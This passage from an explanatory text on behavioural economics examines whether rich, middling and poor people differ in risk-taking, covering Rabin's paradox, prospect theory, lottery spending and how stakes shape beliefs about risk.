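Barsky and colleagues found an average risk tolerance (one divided by relative risk aversion) of about 0.25. Average tolerance fell slightly from the poorest fifth of respondents to those around the middle, then rose towards the richest, whether people were ranked by income or by wealth. The groups differed by only a few hundredths. A person with a tolerance of 0.26 would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of doubling her income and a 50% chance of losing up to 19.6% of it. With a tolerance of 0.23, she would risk losing up to 17.5%.

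Because the cuts are percentages, the U-shape is in people's willingness to risk a share of their income. People in the middle may not be the least willing to risk a fixed sum. Suppose three people earn 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000, and have risk tolerances of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.26. Their tolerance for bets of a fixed sum is their risk tolerance multiplied by their income, which gives 5,200, 13,800 and 52,000. The middle earner is the least willing of the three to risk a given percentage of income, but has more than twice the poorest earner's tolerance for risking a given amount of money.

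Such a small difference could also come from mistakes. Someone who answered both questions at random would have a 25% chance of being in the most cautious group, compared with 65% of all respondents, so confusion makes people look bolder on average. If an extra tenth of the poorest respondents answered at random, their share in the most cautious group would fall by about four percentage points, even if their real attitude to risk was the same as everyone else's. The questions are fairly complicated, and poorer respondents had less schooling on average, so this may explain some of the left side of the U.

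The right side of the U is also hard to interpret, because people who like risk may have become rich by taking it. As in the earlier example of 800 people, this can produce a U even if wealth doesn't affect anyone's attitude to risk.

Barsky and colleagues found that people whose answers showed more tolerance for risk were more likely to smoke, drink, go without insurance and own shares. But the answers explained only a small fraction of the differences in what people did.

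### U-shapes in smaller studies

Annemie Maertens, A. V. Chari and David Just reported in 2014 that risk-taking was also U-shaped among Indian farmers, and Lawrence Kuznar found something similar among 23 herders in the Andes in 2001. Kuznar's sample is too small to be convincing. Dividing it into poor, middling and rich groups leaves seven or eight herders in each, so two unusual herders could create or remove the U. Also, a farmer with average wealth for a poor village may be close to hunger, so her caution could support the desperation threshold model without being evidence about the middle class.

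In most experiments, income and wealth predict very little about how much risk people take. Friedman and Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, reviewed sixty years of research and found that the effects of income, wealth and other personal characteristics were small and inconsistent. In Hans Binswanger's experiments with Indian farmers, wealth, schooling, age and caste made no significant difference; only a farmer's luck in earlier rounds did. Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath found that small-scale farmers in Chile and Tanzania preferred risk on average, and that wealth only marginally helped to predict who took risks.

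People in the middle could still be the most cautious even if the overall relationship is weak. If the poorest and richest people take equal amounts of risk and the middle takes less, a straight line through their choices will be flat. A study of 181 students and staff at Georgia State University, which Friedman and Sunder also discuss, compared separate income groups and found that people from upper-middle-income households were slightly more cautious than those with higher or lower incomes. This was one of three small differences the researchers found after testing many characteristics, so it could easily be due to chance. The most cautious people in this study were also above the middle, whereas Barsky and colleagues found them near it.

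### Lottery tickets

Lottery spending shows a different pattern. Du Buisson de Courson estimates that residents of the poorest American zip codes spend thirty times as large a share of their income on lotteries as residents of the richest, an even wider gap than in dollars spent. Tshuva cites studies from several countries and periods which find that poorer people spend a larger share of their income on legal gambling. Some also find that they spend more in total. If both rich and poor people liked this kind of risk, the share should rise again among the rich, but these studies show no such rise.

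This doesn't fit a simple U well, but it partly supports Friedman and Savage. Their curve explains why a fairly poor person might buy a ticket with a tiny chance of lifting her into a higher class, even though she would refuse an even bet for a large sum. It also explains why the rich don't buy tickets. But it can't explain why people in the middle, who should like gambling most according to the curve, don't stake most of their savings at even odds.

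In a 2008 study, Emily Haisley, Romel Mostafa and George Loewenstein tested whether feeling poor makes people buy lottery tickets. They paid travellers at a Pittsburgh bus station $5 to fill in a survey, then offered to sell them tickets for $1 each. One version of the survey had income categories that put most respondents near the bottom of the scale, and another put them nearer the middle. People made to feel poorer by the first version bought nearly twice as many tickets. In another experiment, people bought more tickets after thinking about how rich and poor have unequal chances in areas such as education and work, but equal chances in a lottery.

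The researchers chose who saw which survey, so differences in education, taste or real income can't easily explain the result. It supports the idea that people gamble partly to improve their position. But most participants were not well off, and each could spend only a few dollars. The experiments also compared feeling poor with feeling average and had no group that felt rich, so they cover at most the poorer half of a U-shaped pattern in which people at both ends take more risks than those in the middle.

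### Renters who give up on a home

A house is probably the most important indivisible purchase for people in the middle. Suppose two renters each need 50,000 for a deposit and can save 5,000 a year. One has 45,000 and can buy in a year, but if she loses 10,000 on an investment, she will have to wait three years. The other has 2,000 and would need almost ten years, during which house prices may rise faster than her savings. She might reasonably decide that ordinary saving will never be enough, and either spend the money or put it into something that could multiply it.

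Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo (2025) found this kind of behaviour among American households. As people became less likely ever to own a home, they spent more relative to their wealth, put less effort into work, and chose riskier investments such as cryptocurrency. The pattern was clearest among renters with relatively little wealth. In Lee and Yoo's model of lifetime saving, the effects of these choices accumulate, leaving renters who give up on buying much poorer at the end of their working lives than those who keep hoping to buy.

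This could explain why people in the middle are cautious. People close to buying have a deposit to protect. Those who have just bought often have a large mortgage, and such commitments make a household more sensitive to any loss. Richer owners have paid off their homes or could easily do so. However, renters who buy cryptocurrency may differ from other renters in age, optimism and taste for risk, and it is hard to observe when somebody gives up on buying a home. Better evidence would come from following renters in places where house prices suddenly moved out of reach and comparing them with similar renters elsewhere.

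### Where the caution is

The poor and the rich mostly take different kinds of risk. Poor people buy more lottery tickets, which lose money on average but offer a tiny chance of a life-changing win. Rich people own more shares and businesses, which usually have a positive expected return. A researcher who counted both as "taking risks" could find that people in the middle take the fewest, even though they are more willing than the poor to buy shares and more willing than the rich to buy lottery tickets.

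When a favourable bet is for a fixed sum, people in the middle are generally bolder than poorer people, except for the few poorer people who are desperate. When the bet is for a fixed share of income, the best evidence that people in the middle are the most cautious comes from the American survey, but the difference was small and the job offers were imaginary. The evidence that they are the most cautious about breaking professional conventions is somewhat stronger, but it comes from lawyers and analysts rather than households.

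The most cautious people may be much poorer than people with average incomes. If the least secure people in the French and British survey really do take more risks than those slightly better off, caution is greatest among people who can just about pay their rent.

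## Does the level of wealth matter, or the change from where a person started?

Suppose the stakes of the coin flip were a hundredth as large, so that a win paid 120 and a loss cost 100. A person with logarithmic utility should accept if they own more than 600. Many people with far more than that refuse bets like this one, even though they could lose 100 and still afford everything they need. Low wealth doesn't explain their caution very well. Perhaps they dislike the loss itself, however much they would have left.

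In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that if the bend in the utility curve is the only source of caution, a person who refuses small favourable bets at every level of wealth must also refuse large bets that almost anyone would take.

### From a small refusal to an absurd one

Suppose a woman with a concave utility curve refuses the small flip whatever she owns. Then winning 120 can't add more utility than losing 100 takes away. Each unit she could win is worth at least as much to her as the last of them, and each unit she could lose is worth at most as much as the last she would give up. So

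120 × u'(w + 120) ≤ 100 × u'(w − 100).

An extra unit of money is therefore worth at most five sixths as much to her when she is 220 richer. She would refuse the flip at that level of wealth too, so the value falls by at least a sixth of what remains over the next 220, and so on.

| Change in her wealth | Value of one more unit, compared with now |
|---|---|
| −1,100 | At least 2.49 |
| −220 | At least 1.20 |
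| None | 1 |
| +220 | At most 0.83 |
| +1,100 | At most 0.40 |
| +2,200 | At most 0.16 |
| +11,000 | At most 0.00011 |

Suppose one more unit of money now gives her one unit of utility. The value of extra money falls so quickly that no prize, however large, can add more than 1,320 units of utility, but losing 1,100 would lower her utility by more than 1,600 units. She should refuse any even bet in which she could lose 1,100, and so should a millionaire who also refuses the small flip at every level of wealth. Neither should take the original flip, even if a win paid a billion instead of 12,000.

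*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* lists many results of this kind, all for bets at even odds.

| Someone who always refuses to | Must also refuse to |
|---|---|
| Lose $100 or win $101 | Lose $10,000 or win any sum |
| Lose $100 or win $105 | Lose $2,000 or win any sum |
| Lose $100 or win $110 | Lose $1,000 or win any sum |
| Lose $1,000 or win $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or win any sum |
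| Lose $10,000 or win $11,000 | Lose $100,000 or win any sum |

Even if a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 only when she owns less than $350,000, with $340,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

Paul Samuelson had come close to this argument in 1963. A colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses one of these bets across a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred, and concluded that his colleague was mistaken. Rabin blames the theory instead. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, so the colleague was right to want them.

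### Does anybody refuse at every level of wealth?

One reply is that Rabin's premise is false. A person who owns 60,000 needs a relative risk aversion of about 100 to refuse the flip that wins 120 or loses 100, and a person who owns 300,000 needs about 500. Most published estimates are far lower. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, argue on similar grounds that the paradox appears only with levels of risk aversion that researchers don't observe. A person with a realistic utility curve would start to accept the small bet as she got richer, so the absurd conclusion would not follow.

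This saves the theory only if people with ordinary wealth do accept such bets, and experiments have produced conflicting results on that. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) describes how James Cox and colleagues offered 41 German students a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of getting €110 more or €100 less than that sum. The six sure sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and a majority turned down the bet each time. However, the students had only a small chance of receiving any of this money, so they may have treated it as imaginary.

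In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) used smaller sums that they could afford to pay. They asked 590 students at Georgia State University to make 28 choices each. One choice was between a sure $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25. Another was between a sure $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145. Both bets risk $8 to gain $10, but the estimated chance of choosing the sure sum fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135. These students did not refuse the bet at every level of wealth, so Rabin's premise fails for them.

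But the result doesn't fit the wealth theory well either. An extra $120 is trivial compared with what a student will earn in her life, so it should hardly change her attitude to an $8 loss. The students probably compared the $8 with the $15 or $135 on the screen and didn't think about their total wealth.

### Is a prize part of a person's wealth?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions apply to lotteries over "prizes" and don't require a prize to be a total amount of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj therefore argue, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, that Rabin's theorem refutes only the version of expected utility theory in which people add every possible win or loss to what they own. In another version, which economists often use to study auctions, utility depends only on the sum won or lost.

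In their example, each unit lost lowers utility by 0.9, and a gain of *y* raises it by about *y* to the power of 0.9. A person with this utility function will risk 100 at even odds only for a prize of at least 149, so she refuses to risk it for 110. But she will risk 1,680 to win 3,412, which is cautious, though not absurd. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her, because she measures each bet's gains and losses from zero, so getting richer doesn't move her along the curve.

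This solution makes wealth irrelevant. With the same function, a person would risk 10,000 only for a prize of at least about 24,750, whether she owned 20,000 or 1,000,000. In an earlier paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001), Cox and Sadiraj themselves thought it implausible that people would put the same amount into risky investments regardless of their wealth. They proposed a utility function that depends on both wealth and winnings but doesn't simply add them together.

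Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2011) tested this compromise in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* by matching Danish adults' choices between lotteries with official records of their wealth. The Danes chose as if they combined the prizes with a small fraction of what they owned. For illustration, a woman with 60,000 and logarithmic utility who counted only 1% of her wealth would be indifferent between accepting and refusing the flip that wins 120 or loses 100. This describes her caution well but doesn't explain why she leaves out the other 99%. She would also have to count much more of her wealth before deciding whether to risk 10,000.

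Rabin's argument may also count against other theories. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, extend it to theories in which people don't weight outcomes by their exact probabilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues object that this extension relies on an unrealistic assumption about how people treat background risks. Cox and Sadiraj show that if people were similarly cautious about small bets in which they could only gain, this would count against any theory with a value function that is concave for gains, but they leave open whether people actually choose that way.

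### Counting from a reference point

Harry Markowitz had already measured utility from a person's customary wealth. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky went further and based a new theory of choice on gains and losses. In their theory, people first settle on a reference point, the level from which they count gains and losses. The reference point is usually what they have now, but it may be what they expected to have. If more tax than expected is taken from a paycheck, it feels like a loss even to someone whose pay has gone up.

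A value function *v* then gives the value of each gain or loss. It is usually concave for gains, so people prefer a sure gain to a fair bet, and convex for losses, so they will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. The value of a bet that pays *x* with probability *p* and costs *y* with probability *q* is

π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(−y),

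where π replaces each probability with a decision weight. Very small probabilities usually get too much weight, which helps to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people care about changes in wealth or final wealth by giving two groups the same choice in different words. One group of 70 people imagined they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds and chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group of 68 imagined they had been given 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both groups, the sure option left a person 1,500 richer, and the bet left them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Yet 84% of the first group chose the sure option, while 69% of the second chose the bet. The money was imaginary, but the sums were substantial, since a typical family earned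 about 3,000 a month.

Two people can each choose between owning 100,000 for certain and an even chance of owning 95,000 or 105,000. If utility depends only on final wealth, their starting points don't affect the choice. Under prospect theory, a person who started with 95,000 sees the certain option as a gain of 5,000 and will probably take it, while a person who started with 105,000 sees it as a loss of 5,000 and will probably gamble.

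In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of *x* at x^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25 × x^0.88. The next table applies these formulas, without decision weights, to three people who each own 100,000 now but still measure gains and losses from what they owned last month.

| Owned last month | Certainty equivalent of winning 12,000 or losing 10,000 | Certainty equivalent of winning or losing 10,000 |
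|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | +633 | −317 |
| 100,000 | −1,967 | −2,333 |
| 120,000 | +1,411 | +317 |

With logarithmic utility, all three would value the first bet at +399 and the second at −501. Under prospect theory, the person whose wealth hasn't changed is the most cautious. The newly richer person could lose the first bet and still be ahead, so she accepts it. The newly poorer person accepts even the second bet, which has an expected value of zero, because she is already behind and further losses hurt less.

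These predictions depend on how quickly people adapt. Once the other two come to think of 100,000 as normal, they should choose like the person in the middle row. Prospect theory doesn't predict how long that takes, so a researcher who doesn't know a person's reference point can explain almost any choice afterwards.

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoided some of this freedom by changing only the description of a bet. They first asked 77 students in Rotterdam whether they would accept an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, and 88% refused. They then offered the students two versions of nearly the same bet. In the first, students received €11 and could risk losing €10 of it to win €11 more. In the second, they received €1 and chose between a sure €10 and an even chance of €21. The possible final sums were the same in both versions, but 78% refused the bet when it mentioned a loss, compared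 with 62% when it didn't.

The researchers also measured how each student weighted probabilities, found that this did not explain the refusals, and concluded that loss aversion was the only cause. The sixteen-point difference supports a role for loss aversion, but it comes from a small group playing for small sums. Even when nobody mentioned a loss, 62% preferred the safe option, although with so few students this was not clearly different from half.

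Loss aversion can also explain why Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet but would have accepted a hundred. An even chance of losing $100 is unpleasant enough to refuse if he considers each bet separately, but if he considers all hundred together, he almost certainly won't lose money overall.

### After a win or a loss

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson studied how earlier wins and losses affect the next bet, using real money for some of the bets. People took more risk after a win, which Thaler and Johnson called the house-money effect. Gamblers who are ahead seem to treat a loss as giving back some of the casino's money. After a loss, people usually took less risk, but they found bets that offered a chance to break even especially attractive.

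The second finding only partly fits prospect theory. The person who has lost 20,000 can't recover it all by winning 12,000, so Thaler and Johnson's results suggest she might well refuse the flip that she should accept according to the table. A recent loss can hurt more than the value function implies.

In 2016, Alex Imas proposed that how much risk people take after a loss depends on whether they have paid it. In his experiments, people took more risk if the loss existed only on paper, but less if they had to hand over the money before betting again. Paying seems to make people judge the next bet from their new, lower level of wealth. Christoph Merkle and colleagues later found a similar difference after gains as well as losses, but only for bets that offered a small chance of a large win. A trader whose shares have fallen may therefore take more risk before she sells them than after.

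*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* finds that individual bettors at horse races made riskier bets after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and safer bets after losses. They also liked to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to choose riskier bets. *Windfall Gains and House Money* distinguishes money that people win by gambling from money that they are given. Windfalls consistently made people more tolerant of risk, while winnings did so much less reliably. This matters for many experiments on wealth and risk, because participants usually gamble with money that a researcher has just given them.

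The sums in these studies are mostly small, but Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) studied the television game *Deal or No Deal*, where prizes in the Dutch version went up to €5 million. A contestant owns one closed briefcase and opens others to see which prizes she has not won. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy her briefcase. Among 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, those who had been unlucky or very lucky turned down better offers than those with average luck.

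Frank, a Dutch contestant, had seen the large prizes disappear until only €10 and €10,000 were left. The banker offered him €6,000, which was more than the bet's expected value of €5,005. Frank refused and went home with €10. Anyone with a concave utility curve should have accepted the offer, however rich or poor they were. The game is good evidence that recent changes matter even when the sums are life-changing. But contestants couldn't lose their own money, so the game doesn't show how people behave when they could lose what they already own.

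### Loss or need?

After the 2011 flood in Brisbane, Lionel Page, David Savage and Benno Torgler (2014) compared homeowners who had been flooded with unflooded homeowners near the edge of the water. They offered each person a choice between A$10 and a scratch card with a top prize of A$500,000. Flooded homeowners were about 50% more likely to choose the card. Luck partly determined which homes near the edge flooded, so differences in personality are unlikely to explain this result. If only the level of wealth mattered, and its value to people followed a logarithmic curve, losing wealth should have made them more cautious.

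Prospect theory predicts the result if the homeowners were still measuring gains and losses from what their houses had been worth. But they may also have needed a large sum to repair or replace their homes, and A$10 would not have helped. The desperation threshold would then explain their choice just as well. A loss usually makes a person needier and also puts her below her reference point, so the two effects are hard to separate in field studies.

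In two experiments, Sandeep Mishra and colleagues (2012) separately varied the target participants needed to meet and whether the options were described as gains or losses. Need had the stronger and more consistent effect. When a safe option would not meet the target, people took more risk under either description. They took the most risk when they needed a lot and the options were described as losses. The experimenters set the target themselves, as in other laboratory studies of need, but the result suggests that the description matters most when little depends on the choice.

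### Why large stakes bring wealth back in

Rabin accepted that wealth matters. He thought that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's aversion to very large financial risks, and that expected utility theory is adequate for studying insurance against them. He objected to using the same utility curve to explain why people are cautious both when $100 is at stake and when a house is.

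A model that combines the two influences shows how they change with the stake. Suppose a person has logarithmic utility of wealth, but a fall in utility counts twice as much to her as an equal rise. (Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed a more general theory of this kind in 2006.) The table gives the smallest prize for which she would risk 100 or 10,000 on a fair coin toss.

| Owns before the flip | To risk 100, wealth only | To risk 100, losses count double | To risk 10,000, wealth only | To risk 10,000, losses count double |
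|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100.5 | 201.5 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 100.1 | 200.3 | 11,111 | 23,457 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 10,101 | 20,304 |

When the stake is 100, loss aversion doubles the prize that everyone demands to accept the bet, while being fifty times richer changes it by less than 1%. When the stake is 10,000, the poorest person demands about three times as much as the richest. Loss aversion can therefore explain why both refuse a small favourable bet, while wealth explains most of the difference between them over a large one. If two people own the same amount, a recent gain or loss may explain why only one of them gambles.

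Kahneman and Tversky also expected wealth to make some difference, with the curve of a person's value function becoming straighter as she got richer. They ignored this in most of their work because moderate changes in wealth seemed to have little effect on choices between modest bets. But they thought a person's aversion to losses might rise sharply near the loss that would force her to sell her house. The size of that loss depends on her savings and her mortgage, so for a bet this large a researcher needs to know how much she would have left as well as how much she started with.

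## Do people with different stakes see different odds?

In the examples so far, almost everyone has agreed on the odds and differed only in how much a loss would hurt them. People may also disagree about the odds themselves, such as how likely a share price is to fall or a chemical plant is to have an accident.

Suppose an investment will either gain 12,000 or lose 10,000, and each investor has to estimate the chance of a gain. With logarithmic utility, someone who owns 20,000 should invest only if she thinks the chance is at least about 60%, while someone who owns 1,000,000 needs only about 46%. If the poorer investor refuses, an observer learns only that she puts the chance below about 60%. She might think it is 55% and refuse because she has too little wealth to risk the loss, or 40%, in which case she should refuse however rich she was.

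### Why bets are a poor guide to beliefs

If someone already has a stake in an event, the bets she will take on it don't reliably show how likely she thinks it is. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in 1988. Suppose a woman without flood insurance thinks there is a 10% chance that her street will flood this year, and an extra unit of money would be worth twice as much to her after a flood than if there were no flood. She should be willing to pay about 18 for a small ticket that pays 100 if the street floods. Anyone who took this price as her estimate would think she considers a flood almost twice as likely as she does. Making the ticket smaller doesn't help, because the money is still worth more to her after a flood.

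Researchers can instead ask people for a number, although people may then answer carelessly. A better way to test whether stakes change beliefs is to show everyone the same evidence and decide by chance who gains from which outcome. In 2011, Guy Mayraz did this by asking people to predict wheat prices from charts. He made some of them "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and others "bakers", who earned more if it was low. He also paid everyone for accuracy. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. A farmer who wanted to protect herself against a low price should have predicted a low one, because she would then be paid for accuracy when her other earnings were poor.

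Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found something similar with electric shocks. Participants identified visual patterns and were worse at recognising those that could bring a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. If this happens outside the laboratory, people with a lot to lose may sometimes be too confident. In surveys, however, poor people, who can least afford a loss, are more pessimistic than rich people.

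### Pessimism among people with less money

*Socioeconomic Status and Macroeconomic Expectations* (Das, Kuhnen and Nagel, 2017) uses data from a monthly American survey from 1978 to 2014. From 2002, respondents estimated the chance that $1,000 in a broad share fund would be worth more a year later, and their average answer was about 48%. Outside recessions, people at the top of the income ranking gave answers about 16 percentage points higher than people at the bottom, after adjustment for education, age and other characteristics. A college degree added another 7 points.

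A gap of 16 points is large enough to reverse a decision. Our investment loses money on average if the chance of a gain is 40%, but has an expected value of +2,320 if it is 56%. Two people who disagree in this way should make opposite choices, even if they own the same amount and neither minds risk.

The poorer respondents were also less accurate. Compared with returns since 1926, people at every income level underestimated how often share prices rise over a year, but high earners came closest. High earners' forecasts of unemployment and economic growth were close to those of professional forecasters, while low earners' forecasts were too gloomy.

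Richer people may be more optimistic because pessimistic people earn less. To test this, Das and colleagues looked at respondents the survey had interviewed twice, six months apart. When people's income rank rose, their optimism about the economy tended to rise too, by about a quarter as much as the difference between richer and poorer people would suggest. Lifelong pessimism can't explain that change, but a pay rise may also be a sign that local business is improving, so some of these people may have been reasonably judging the economy by what they saw.

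The gap between rich and poor people's expectations for the economy narrowed in recessions. Das and colleagues explain this with a model in which people overlook possibilities that don't resemble their own experience. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good, middling or bad, scored 1, 0 and −1. Good news arrives 80% of the time in a good economy, 50% in a middling one and 20% in a bad one.

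| Latest news | Forecast by someone who considers all three states | Forecast by someone who overlooks the good state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.40 | −0.29 | 0.69 |
| Bad | −0.40 | −0.62 | 0.22 |

Overlooking the chance of a good economy makes less difference after bad news, when a good economy is unlikely anyway. Consistent with this, Kuhnen and Miu (2017), in an earlier experiment reported in *Socioeconomic Status and Learning from Financial Information*, found that participants of lower social status formed more pessimistic beliefs about the returns on shares and were less likely to invest. The difference arose after good news, to which these participants gave less weight. All participants responded to bad news in much the same way.

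General optimism about the economy accounted for only about 2.5% of the link between income and owning any shares, and 18% of the link between income and the amount invested relative to income. When Das and colleagues used beliefs about share prices instead, the proportion was as high as 47% for some measures. Pessimism may be one reason why most of the Swedish lottery winners who had owned no shares still bought none. These studies measured income and education, not how badly a fall in share prices would hurt each person, so they are good evidence that beliefs vary with social position but weaker evidence that having more to lose causes the pessimism.

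### Seeing useful things as safe

People who benefit from a technology might come to think of it as safer. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic studied why people in surveys rated a hazard as less risky the more beneficial they thought it was. The pattern is puzzling because high risk and high benefit often go together in the world, since people have little reason to tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic found that the pattern depended on how people felt about the hazard in general. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people consult this overall feeling when they judge either risk or benefit.

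Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 1,552 people in Britain and the United States (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a description of either the risks or the benefits, and then rated both again.

| What the description said | Average change in the other rating |
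|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 |

The last row is the exception. Participants who read, for instance, that natural gas can't replace electricity for lighting thought it less useful but not more dangerous.

The other three results are solid evidence that information about benefits can change judgements of risk, and that information about risks can change judgements of benefit. They don't establish that feelings are the cause, because, as Efendic and colleagues point out, people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The experiment also changed what participants read but not their own interests, so it doesn't show whether a worker whose wages come from a nuclear plant thinks an accident less likely than her neighbours do.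 A risk rating of seven out of ten may also combine how likely an accident is with how bad it would be, so it can't be read as a probability.

### Why did white American men see less danger?

The same difficulty affects a much-discussed finding about who worries most. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports telephone interviews in which about 1,500 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, from nuclear waste to suntanning. White men rated every hazard lower than white women did. Nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings, differing significantly only on stress. Researchers call this pattern the "white male effect".

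Much of the difference came from 246 of the 616 white men. Flynn and colleagues identified them by removing the white men with the lowest risk ratings until the average for the rest matched everyone else's. Any group with a lower average will contain some subgroup like this, so its existence proves little. The other differences between these men and the rest of the respondents are more informative. The men had higher incomes, more education and more trust in institutions. For example, 63% of them trusted the experts who build and run nuclear plants, compared with 40% of everyone else. And 32% were willing to let society impose a very small risk on people without their consent, compared with 21% of everyone else.

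Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it", while others are more vulnerable and have less power. If so, this would be a clear case of stakes shaping judgements of risk. Some people do live with more pollution, and about 65% of nonwhite respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45% of white respondents. Both groups could therefore be right about their own lives, but respondents were rating risks to the American public as a whole, and different ratings of the same risk could not both be correct. Adjusting for income, education, politics and how much control people felt they had over risks to their health also barely reduced the differences between groups. Flynn and colleagues accepted that their data could not fully test their explanation. When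 Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) measured people's sense of vulnerability more directly, it helped predict their ratings, but race and sex still mattered.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2005) argued instead, in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, that people dismiss claims of danger when they threaten activities that give their group its standing. A man who admires industry and clear lines of authority has a reason to doubt that factories are poisoning the river. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) called this identity-protective cognition in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. Beliefs still depend on stakes in this account, but the stake is a person's standing rather than their health or money.

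Researchers surveyed 1,844 people and sorted them by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table shows average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, where higher scores mean more concern.

| Group | Favours hierarchy and the individual | Favours equality and the community |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 3.23 |
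| White women | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.34 |

White men with egalitarian, communal values were about as worried as Black men and women, which suggests that being a white man does not in itself make people feel safe. Nearly half of the white men were in the first column, compared with 8% of the Black men, so an effect of values could be mistaken for an effect of race. The theory also predicts that women with traditional views of motherhood will be especially likely to believe that abortion damages health, which the vulnerability explanation does not predict. Braman and colleagues reported that the survey's results fitted their theory.

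Only about a dozen Black men in the survey favoured both hierarchy and the individual, so their average is unreliable. The survey also measured values partly with the statement that the country has "gone too far in pushing equal rights". A person's politics could easily determine both her response to this and her answer to a question about global warming. Her values would then predict her view of the risk without having caused it.

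Later research has mostly supported the link with politics. McCright and Dunlap, in *Bringing Ideology In*, used nine Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010 and found that conservative white men worried less about environmental problems than other Americans did. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that the white male effect occurs only among white men who favour hierarchy and individualism. Johnson notes that the difference between white men and others varies from study to study, partly because studies ask different questions. The identity explanation better fits the variation among white men, but feeling vulnerable seems to matter as well. None of these surveys changed people's stakes to test whether their beliefs would change too.

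### Large prizes and the weight of a probability

Even someone who accepts the stated odds may give them less weight when the prize is large. Prospect theory distinguishes a probability from the weight a person gives it in a decision, but it usually assumes that this weight doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, found that this assumption fails for gains. Participants became more cautious as the possible gains grew, mainly because a majority of them gave the probabilities of large gains more conservative weights. The shape of their value curves could not account for the added caution. For losses, Fehr-Duda and colleagues found no consistent change.

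Suppose a man values every unit of money equally, but treats an even chance of winning 100 as if it were 45%, and an even chance of winning 10,000 as if it were 40%. His certainty equivalents are then 45 and 4,000. An economist who assumed that he used the stated probabilities would calculate a relative risk aversion of 0.13 for the small bet and 0.24 for the large one, and might wrongly conclude that money loses its value to him faster at higher levels. A similar shift in how people weigh probabilities could explain some of the extra caution that Holt and Laury found when they multiplied their prizes.

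If asked, the man would still say that the chance was 50%. Better evidence about the coin would therefore change nothing for him, though it might change the mind of somebody who suspected that the coin was biased.

### Do money worries make it harder to think?

A person with urgent bills may also have less attention to spare for working out the odds. Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao published the best-known evidence for this in 2013. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about a financial problem, such as a car repair, then gave them tests of reasoning and self-control. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but the poorer shoppers did much worse when it cost $1,500. The effects were between 0.88 and 0.94 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

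The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India before the harvest, when money was short, and again after it. The farmers solved about 4.4 of ten reasoning puzzles before the harvest and 5.5 after it. Harvest dates varied between farms, so the season alone could not explain the change.

Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten objected that the mall results depended on dividing shoppers into "rich" and "poor". When they used each shopper's actual income, the key result was no longer statistically significant in the main experiments. They also suspected that the farmers had improved through practice. Mani and colleagues replied that the income result held across their experiments taken together, and that practice could not explain the farmers' improvement. But when Carvalho, Meier and Wang compared Americans before and after payday, they found no difference in cognitive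 test results or risk-taking.

In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider research on scarcity. Some results held up strongly and others failed completely, and the team declined to give the field a single success rate. Many of the studies had tried to make people feel short of something for a few minutes, so a failed repeat doesn't show that years of real poverty have no effect.

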